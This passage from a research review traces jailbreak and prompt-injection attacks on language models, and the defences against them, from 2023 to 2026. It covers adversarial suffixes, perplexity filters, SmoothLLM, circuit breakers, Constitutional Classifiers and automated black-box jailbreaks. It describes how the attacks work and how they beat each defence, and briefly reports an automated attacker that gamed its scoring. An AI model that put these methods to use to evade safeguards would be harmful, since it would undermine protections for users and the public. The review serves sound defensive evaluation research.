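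Redwood's test was still better than many that followed, because contractors attacked the finished classifier directly and the team reported how long the attacks took. But 26 minutes is not much of an obstacle for a determined attacker, and the contractors' habits limited what they found.

### Text attacks that failed and image attacks that worked

By 2023 the public was using chatbots that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call this kind of training alignment. Users got around it with jailbreaks they wrote by hand. One early method was to pose as a researcher who needed examples of what a chatbot should never say. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether a computer could find such inputs by searching, as it could with images and sound.

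Researchers used two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make chatbots produce toxic words. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, but could not alter the markers that separate the user's messages from the chatbot's. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot with some alignment training, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

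To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had solutions. They used GPT-2, an older model that is easier to attack. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but putting "The first name [" before "Barack" makes a closing bracket the likely next token. The researchers tried huge numbers of such openings by brute force and recorded the rare continuations that some produced. They then tested whether each attack could find any opening that gave the same continuation.

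ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. When an attack misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure against a model does not show that the model has no weakness. The 2019 guide to testing had recommended a similar check, trying attacks on defences that others had already broken.

The researchers also attacked models that accept images as well as text. With images, they could use gradients to adjust the pixels directly, and they made every model they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would work too, and warned that the failure of existing text attacks did not prove the models were safe.

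*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey published that September, cited the work as showing that aligned models "can effectively counter a wide range of (white-box) NLP attacks", but left out the warning. The survey accurately described the first experiment, but the puzzles had shown that this experiment was weak evidence of robustness. A stronger attack had also appeared by then.

### The greedy coordinate gradient attack

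Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published that attack in July 2023, a month after the conjecture, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help.

Let $r$ be the request, $s$ the suffix and $t$ an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The attack looks for the suffix that minimises

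$$L(s) = -\log p(t \mid r, s) = -\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid r, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $t_i$ is the opening's $i$th token. Suppose that an opening has three tokens and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0072, so the loss is 4.93. If a suffix raises the first probability to 0.6 and leaves the others alone, the product becomes 0.432 and the loss falls to 0.84. Most of the loss came from the first token, where the model in effect chooses between helping and refusing.

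Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech had also raised the probability of a chosen text, but that text was itself the attacker's goal. Someone attacking a chatbot makes an agreeable opening to the reply more probable because the harmful answer they want usually follows it.

Searching for the input is much harder with text than with audio. An attacker can change thousands of samples in a recording at once, each by a tiny amount, and the gradient predicts the effect of such small changes quite well. Many of these small steps add up. A token can't be changed slightly, so the attacker has to replace it with another token, and the gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of such a large change.

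There are also too many possible suffixes to test them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, and 640,000 ways to replace one token in a given suffix. Zou and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to pick promising replacements, then ran the model to see how well they worked. One run for a 20-token suffix tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total.

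When it built a new suffix for each request, the attack worked on 99% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 56% of those to Llama 2, a more carefully aligned model from Meta. A single suffix built on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama 2. These results confirmed the conjecture, but the better search explains only part of them. AutoPrompt, a similar method from 2020, worked on 95% of requests to Vicuna when the researchers gave it the same agreeable openings to aim for.

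### How far the suffixes transferred

The result that attracted the most attention was transfer. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. They reported the share of 388 harmful requests that each chatbot tried to answer:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
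| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 1.8% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

The headline figures come from the bottom row, where a request counts as a success if any of three short suffixes, or a long one made by joining them, got an answer. The 2019 guide recommended counting this way to judge a defence, but the result overstates how reliably any one suffix transfers. PaLM-2's figures also favour the attacker, since the researchers took eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

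Even the lower figures were a surprise, because targeted attacks on speech recognition had failed to transfer between copies of DeepSpeech. One possible reason for the transfer is that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled the GPT models. Transfer got worse when the search ran too long, which suggests that the later suffixes fitted the models used in the search too closely. Chen and colleagues had offered the same explanation for failed transfer in speech.

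Later studies found less transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the result for GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Suffixes did not transfer reliably to models trained on people's preferences between answers, or even between two sizes of Llama 2. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes do transfer, but that it depends on the model, the request and the suffix. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which is less strongly aligned, than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2.

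*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes in prompt injections. Suffixes built on a small Qwen model worked on larger Qwen models about 22% to 36% of the time, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at best 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Transfer of this kind of attack now looks closer to what researchers had found in speech than the 2023 headlines suggested. These results are weak evidence about jailbreaks in ordinary language, which do not depend on the fine details of one model.

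### Filters, paraphrases and training

In September 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the main types of image defence against the new attack in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They cited the broken detectors of 2017, the gradient masking of 2018 and the re-tests of 2020, and discussed how an adaptive attacker might respond to each defence.

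Their first defence used the fact that the suffixes were gibberish. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For $n$ tokens, its logarithm is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A prompt's perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if it gives each one 1 in 5,000. Jain and colleagues rejected any prompt that scored higher than the highest-scoring prompt in a set of ordinarily worded harmful requests. A second version of the filter checked the prompt in pieces of ten tokens, so that a long normal passage could not hide a short strange one. Together the two versions caught practically every suffix, but on average they also rejected 6% and 9% of harmless prompts, respectively, which the researchers considered too many for a filter used alone.

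They then had the attack search for suffixes that were both effective and unsurprising, but such suffixes were hard to find. Their best reported version, which used a shorter suffix, got a harmful answer 52% of the time without the filter and passed the ten-token check 32% of the time. They would have expected an attack on images to "quickly melt through the combined objective".

The second defence used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt before it reached the chatbot, which usually removed the suffix. The attack's success rate against Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. Answers to ordinary prompts got about 10% worse. The researchers were less optimistic about how this defence would fare against an adaptive attacker. Using Llama 2 as the paraphraser, they showed that someone with access to its internals could make it return the adversarial text intact, although they did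 not carry out the complete attack.

A milder defence split tokens into smaller pieces at random, which cut the ordinary attack's success rate against Vicuna from 79% to 52%. An attack adapted to this defence succeeded only 11% of the time, but it succeeded only 7% of the time when there was no defence. The adapted attack was weak, so its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

Adversarial training had been the most dependable defence for images, but it needs new attacks at every training step, and each suffix could take hours to compute. Jain and colleagues instead trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts written by people. The suffix attack, which was a different kind of attack from those used in training, still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

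Nobody inspects a chatbot prompt for small alterations, so Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the alteration. They allowed 513,000 model evaluations across two models, the same number they attributed to the original attack. A defence that makes attacks require more computation has some practical value, but the amount required depends on the best search method known at the time. The researchers acknowledged that the weakness of text searches might or might not "rapidly change in the future".

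### A vote among altered prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing about 10% of a suffix's characters at random was often enough to make it fail. Their defence makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in every copy and collects the model's answers. It then takes a vote on whether the prompt is a jailbreak and returns one of the answers on the winning side.

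Without SmoothLLM, adversarial suffixes succeeded against Vicuna 98% of the time and against Llama 2 about half of the time. With more than six copies of the prompt and enough altered characters, both rates fell below 1%. The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites the request in ordinary language until another answers it, and only halved PAIR's success against Vicuna and GPT-4. SmoothLLM also impaired ordinary use, and in one setting Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

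The defence came with a mathematical guarantee. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the chance that at least half of $N$ copies defeat it is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this comes to 99.4%. With $\alpha = 0.3$ it is 15%, which is worse than using one copy. Voting amplifies the more likely outcome, so the defence depends on the attack being fragile. Robey and colleagues assumed that changing at least some fixed number of characters in the suffix always stops the attack. That was roughly true of existing suffixes, but nobody had built those to survive random changes.

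Attackers of speech and image systems had already solved this problem by searching for changes that still worked after random noise, echoes or resizing. Robey and colleagues ran an adaptive test, which they called the "gold standard". Because the search could not compute gradients through the random character changes, they attacked a smoother imitation of the defence and transferred the suffixes to the real one. These suffixes were no stronger than ones built without knowledge of SmoothLLM, which the researchers took as a sign of resistance. By the standards of 2019, it was at least as much a reason to suspect that the imitation was flawed, since knowing about a defence should help an attacker.

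They also pointed out that the attack needs about 256,000 queries for one suffix, while the defence usually needs no more than 20 per prompt. That comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker makes those queries once for a suffix that may work on many requests, while the defender makes extra queries for every prompt from every user. With ten copies per prompt, the defender has made 256,000 queries after 25,600 prompts.

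### Shared test sets

By early 2024 there were many attacks and defences, but few of their results were comparable. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier papers had tested attacks in at least nine different ways. Changing only the length of the answers collected could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench standardised these details. It contains 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour, 110 of which involve images, and reserves 410 for the final test so that nobody tunes a method on them. The researchers ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked well on all the models. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

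A language model trained as an automated judge classified each answer as harmful or not. This made large tests practical but introduced errors. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) later compared several judges against their own hand labels for 2,000 answers in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. HarmBench's judge missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks. Two others missed 42% and 52%, enough to make a weak defence look about twice as good as it was.

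Mazeika and colleagues also made adversarial training fast enough to be practical. Their method, R2D2, kept a pool of 180 suffixes and updated some of them against the current model at each step, instead of building every attack from scratch. Training took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. The suffix attack succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the smallest Llama 2 chatbot. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, including PAIR, and two Llama 2 models did better on average across all the attacks. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different kinds of attack.

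A shared test is better suited to comparing models, its main purpose, than to judging a new defence. HarmBench can recompute some attacks for each model, so it is more demanding than a file of saved prompts, but its list of methods is fixed and none of them accounts for defences invented later. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2020 against turning their own attacks into a standard test. Researchers nevertheless used HarmBench to support claims about new defences, including circuit breakers, a 2024 method that interferes with a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful.

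### A limit based on natural text

Boreiko and colleagues criticised such benchmarks for leaving out adaptive attacks, and tried to give text attacks something like the size limit used for images. Their attacker could write anything that was not too unlike natural text. They measured this by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens from web pages, books, computer code and other sources. If $C$ is a count, the probability that token $w$ follows token $v$ is roughly

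$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{C(v, w)}{C(v)},$$

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The perplexity of a stretch of eight tokens is the geometric mean of $1/P$ over its seven pairs. The limit was 38,276, which let through 99.9% of ordinary text.

Suppose a typical pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and a very strange pair has a probability of 1 in a billion. A stretch with two strange pairs has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes, but one with three has a perplexity of 100,000 and fails. The rule therefore allows an occasional odd combination, such as a rare name, but rejects continuous gibberish. It also takes little computation and is easy to inspect, unlike a filter that uses a neural network.

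The filter stopped almost all of the original suffix attacks. The researchers then adapted five attacks to it. The strongest, a random search that needs no gradients, succeeded 89% of the time on average across ten models without the filter and 82% with it. The greedy coordinate gradient attack's success rate fell from 28% to 24%. Both still did better than PAIR, which had produced fluent text from the start. The researchers' first adaptations of the random search were weaker, and they improved it after talking to its inventors.

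Boreiko and colleagues also tested the kind of filter that Jain and colleagues had studied. Against Llama 2, the adapted random search succeeded 62% of the time whether the filter used token pairs or the model's own perplexity, compared with 90% without a filter. With the model-based filter, the attack needed only about four and a half times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues wrote that the low success rates in the 2023 study had created a "false sense of security", a phrase from the title of the 2018 paper on gradient masking. It was an open question in 2023 whether text searches would improve enough to beat simple filters, and within about a year they had.

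A stricter limit, which accepted only 95% of ordinary text, was more effective. The random search then had difficulty succeeding more than 25% of the time against Llama 2, but the filter also rejected many more legitimate prompts. The lenient limit rejected only 0.3% of a set of requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

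## 2024 to 2026: language model defences are tested again

By early 2024 a few chatbots, including Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude models, had held up well against most published jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) showed that simple attacks could beat them all when adapted to each model. The first results came out in April 2024.

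The researchers wrote a prompt template that pushed a model towards answering, and adjusted or replaced it when it failed on a model. Where they could see the probabilities of a model's next token, they also added a suffix and improved it by random search, keeping a change if it made an agreeable first word more likely. The search needs no gradients, and Boreiko and colleagues later adapted it to get past perplexity filters. Claude's interface did not show probabilities, but it let customers write the start of the model's answer, so the researchers used that instead.

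These attacks succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against every model in the main results, including Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against the smallest Llama 2 chatbot, the template alone never worked. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%.

R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained on a changing pool of suffixes, also failed on every request. The suffix attack used in its training had succeeded only 5.9% of the time, but R2D2 was very sensitive to prompts that contained an example of the unwanted behaviour. No single attack worked on every model.

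### Circuit breakers

In June 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ambitious defence that interrupts a model while it is producing a harmful answer. The team knew the attacks well. Andy Zou had led the 2023 work on adversarial suffixes, and Andriushchenko was a co-author of the new paper.

While a language model reads and writes, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a harmful answer depends on certain representations whatever prompt produced it, so a defence that disrupts them need not anticipate particular attacks. They trained a copy of the model on two kinds of text. On harmful text, the training minimises

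$$\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{orig}},\, r_{\text{new}})\bigr),$$

where $r_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's representation and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the copy's. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are. The two models start out identical, so the cosine starts at 1. Training then turns the copy's representation away from the original, and the copy can no longer continue the harmful answer coherently.

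On ordinary text, training instead minimises the distance $\|r_{\text{orig}} - r_{\text{new}}\|_2$, which keeps the copy useful. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

Zou and colleagues tested the result on HarmBench requests under ten conditions, nine of them attacks. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama 3 model and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model, while scores on general tests hardly changed. They called the method "attack-agnostic", but they had chosen its settings using static attack cases from HarmBench.

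One of the nine attacks gave reason to doubt the defence. It directly adjusted the numbers that represent the input tokens, which ordinary users cannot do, so it could follow gradients as smoothly as an attack on an image. It succeeded 80.4% of the time against the original Llama 3 model but only 9.6% of the time against the model with circuit breakers. Tramèr and colleagues had called a similar result for an image defence a "tell-tale sign" of gradient masking.

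That inference does not necessarily hold for language models. An attacker allowed to change every pixel can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so a successful input certainly exists. If circuit breakers had removed a language model's ability to give harmful answers, there might be no successful input.

Some later attacks got past circuit breakers. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 blog post, points out that all the original attacks tried to make the model begin its reply with a particular kind of agreeable opening. The defence was moderately vulnerable to attacks that aimed for a different opening, and a white-box attack guided by the model's internal activity broke it easily. One reader replied that little could be concluded from this experiment. Attacks not adapted to the defence still did badly. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) used a model that generates suffixes in bulk, and with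 200 tries per request it got past circuit breakers on 10 of 520 requests. But in 2025 Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model on the defence's responses, and it succeeded on 100% of requests.

The gradient attack was free to adjust a set of numbers, and any text prompt corresponds to one setting of them. The attack had therefore probably missed inputs that would have succeeded. Masked gradients may have contributed, but the better-supported explanation is that the attacks had too narrow a goal. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same fault in 2020 in the tests of several image defences.

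Gradient masking was still a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a new image defence and found that two existing checks would have given strong evidence of gradient masking. One was simply to plot how the loss changes around an input.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The broadest re-test is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and used four kinds of attack:

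- **Gradient search** is the suffix attack from 2023. The researchers considered it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success. For each test case the attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts, and it saw the defended system's response and a score after each attempt.
- **Evolutionary search** asks one language model to improve on earlier attempts and another to score the results. It could query the target up to 800 times per case.
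- **Human red-teaming** pays people to break the system.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and checked the successes by hand. The table compares nine of the defences with their results against existing attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Success of existing attacks | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 1% | Over 95% |
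| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 4% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful representations | 3.8% or 9.8%, depending on the model | 100% |
| Protect AI | Detects suspicious text | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects suspicious text | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detects suspicious text | 28% | 90% |
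| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The other three defences did no better. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, let through 98% of attacks. StruQ, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, failed in every case. Data Sentinel tells a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the second model fails. The attacker bypassed this check every time and still made the main model do a different task with more than 80% accuracy.

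MELON also relies on secrecy, since an attacker who does not know about the second run has no reason to make the attack behave differently during it. Keeping the second run secret lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, that protection should not count, because anybody could read how MELON works in the paper that introduced it.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests used different tasks and models. Most of the prompt injection tests used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, travel bookings and similar work. Its static attack is a fixed template, and how well it does depends heavily on the model underneath:

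| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

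The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the cases. A researcher who tested a new defence on this model with the static attack would get a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

The 1% attack success rate in the first table also overstates how much Spotlighting helps. Spotlighting was combined with the MetaSecAlign model, which let through only 5% of the static attacks by itself. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the static attack's success rate from 30% to 28%.

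PIGuard did best among the detectors, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubted that PIGuard would keep its remaining protection if it were adjusted to raise fewer false alarms. They still thought detectors were worth having against unsophisticated attackers. They also expected attacks on GPT-5 Mini to succeed more often with more searches run in parallel, though they did not show this.

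Nasr and colleagues did not test systems such as CaMeL, because their attack could not have worked against them. In these systems, the model plans its actions before it reads any outside text, so a malicious web page or email cannot add a step to the plan. Such systems cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, and Nasr and colleagues note that this makes them noticeably less useful. The results therefore apply to defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, and are not a failure rate for all language model defences.

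An earlier, smaller study had reached a similar result. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), in 2025 Zhan and colleagues adapted attacks to eight defences against prompt injection and got past each one more than half of the time.

### Five hundred people and a small chance

In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges. Each challenge asked them to write text that would make an AI agent carry out an unwanted action while it worked for someone else. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and try again, but did not know which defence, if any, was in place.

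Most individual attempts failed. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded, compared with 2.7% without it. Reported in isolation, the lower figure would suggest a strong defence. But suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Even at a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is about 78%. Real attempts are not independent. People learn from their failures, which helps the attacker, but they may also submit many versions of the same bad idea, in which case 500 attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The calculation still shows why the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of security when an attacker can easily keep trying and needs to succeed only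 once.

The rates also depend on who takes part. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without the PromptGuard detector and 23.8% of the time with it. A detector seems unlikely to help an attacker, so the increase probably came from differences in who tried each version or how often they repeated a successful text.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while in each combination at least one person succeeded. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each case while the search had a single run. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

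This reverses what researchers had seen with images and sound, where programs were always the stronger attackers because nobody can work out by hand which of 16,000 audio samples per second to alter. People manipulate language every day, so testing a language model only against automated attacks may leave out its most capable attackers.

### Errors in the measurements

An attack success rate also depends on how researchers sample requests, set up the model and decide what counts as success. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues examined each of these steps in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025).

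Many tests use only 50 to 150 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so two defences that score 45% and 55% on a test of this size may be equally good. Larger differences can be detected with fewer requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on all 50 of their requests, which gives an interval from about 93% to 100%, assuming that the judge was right and the requests were typical. Beyer and colleagues cite that study as a case where a small sample was enough.

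Details that papers often leave out can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as the defence does. Beyer and colleagues ran the 2023 suffix attack on the same Llama 3.1 model with several reasonable settings, such as different ways of marking the user's message or of rounding the model's numbers to save memory. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% without the usual opening instructions to the model. In another test, mishandling an invisible space at the start of the desired answer cut the success rate by 28%. Such an error makes the model look safer, and a tester would not see it in the text.

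Automated judges add their own errors. Beyer and colleagues gave more than five million answers to two popular judges and found that the measured success rate could differ by up to 25% for a particular attack and 24% for a particular model. They also cite a finding that judges more often mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one when the model has circuit breakers, which makes that defence look worse than it is. Andriushchenko and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge and checked its decisions by hand. About 20% on Claude 2.1 were false positives, so the 100% success rate they report for that model should probably be closer to 80%. For the other models the error was below 5%.

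Repeated attempts make this problem worse, just as they raise an attacker's chances. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful, an attack that tries 100 times and stops at the first answer judged harmful will appear to succeed 63% of the time against a model that never gives a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues recommend separating attacks that get one attempt from those that get many, and checking at least a small sample of answers by hand.

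An automated attacker can also learn to exploit the scoring. While attacking StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning system learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target likely to echo it. This scored highly but was not evidence of how well the defence worked. Scoring errors can make an attack look more effective than it is, just as a weak attack can make a defence look stronger, so the hand checks in the 2025 study matter. However, such errors cannot plausibly explain jumps from 2% to 96%.

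### Defences that paid attackers tried to break

Meanwhile, some companies had begun to pay outsiders to attack their defences. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer while the model writes it. Anthropic's staff wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had Claude generate many examples of each. They translated the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained the classifiers on the results.

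The company was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all questions about a dangerous subject. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from a model protected by a prototype of the defence. They could earn up to $15,000. Nobody found one strategy that worked on all ten. But this was partly a test of a defence too strict to use, because the prototype rejected too many harmless requests. It was also expensive to run.

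Anthropic then built a milder version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, though a difference that small in a sample of 5,000 conversations could be due to chance.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack this version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak. The automated judge refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question.

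This was much better evidence than a low score on a static test set, because capable people with a reason to succeed attacked the actual defence. The result was also useful to security engineers, since the defence did not stop every attacker but made an attack that had often taken minutes take a large group several days.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported weaknesses in the original design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attackers had scattered a harmful request through a long harmless text. Others had made the model answer in a disguised form that a classifier could not interpret from the answer alone. Such disguises also reduced the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another.

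The new design reads each answer together with the question. The final version first uses a probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's own internal numbers, which costs almost nothing. About 5.5% of conversations look suspicious enough for a larger classifier to examine as well. The researchers selected the probe using about 7,000 saved attack conversations, a static test set, but relied on paid attackers for the final test. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one strategy got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

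| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Extra computation, compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would have revealed one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own copy of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests.

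They estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The paid participants had not found one in the previous version either, but according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The number of hours a defence survives is therefore stronger evidence when the attackers are more skilled.

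### An automated attack on the same classifiers

A month later, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published a stronger test, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). They attacked the classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late November 2025 and the classifier that checked prompts to GPT-5. The only feedback their program received was whether each attempt had been blocked. It produced universal jailbreaks for both systems, and these worked on questions about biological misuse that it had not seen. The researchers believe it was the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier one. The attack still needed a simple human-written jailbreak to get past each model's own refusals.

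The attack on Claude's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330. The attack on GPT-5's took 800,000 queries and cost $210. The people Cunningham and colleagues paid to attack their final system had made 198,000 attempts in total, so for a few hundred dollars a program could make three to four times as many attempts as a large group of people.

Davies and colleagues also explain why the attack would be harder outside a test. The classifiers blocked a very large number of queries, and the work on GPT-5 used accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. A company that monitors accounts for repeated blocked requests could have stopped an ordinary attacker long before the attack was complete. The method also took months to develop, and Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people. The researchers recommend monitoring many requests together, because they think judging each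 conversation separately is unlikely to stop this kind of attack.

That advice affects how to test the defence. If account bans are part of it, a test should measure how many queries an attacker can make before the company notices, rather than allow unlimited queries. If the defence is only the classifiers, it has failed. The attack still worked after it was published. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used the latest deployed classifier to check conversations with three Claude models and found that the attack evaded it for 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts. The models lost less than 5% of their ability to answer difficult questions, so the attack largely avoided the loss of capability that earlier disguises had caused.

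Government testers have also taken part in developing such defences. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK institute and its US counterpart for attacking various versions of their system. Other developers still tested with known attacks. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 and Meta's documentation for PromptGuard among their examples of testing with fixed sets of prompts.

### Agents that test defences

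A good adaptive attack used to need an expert with time to study the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark to measure whether language models could do this work themselves, by writing programs that break published image defences. The benchmark used image defences because there were so many to try.

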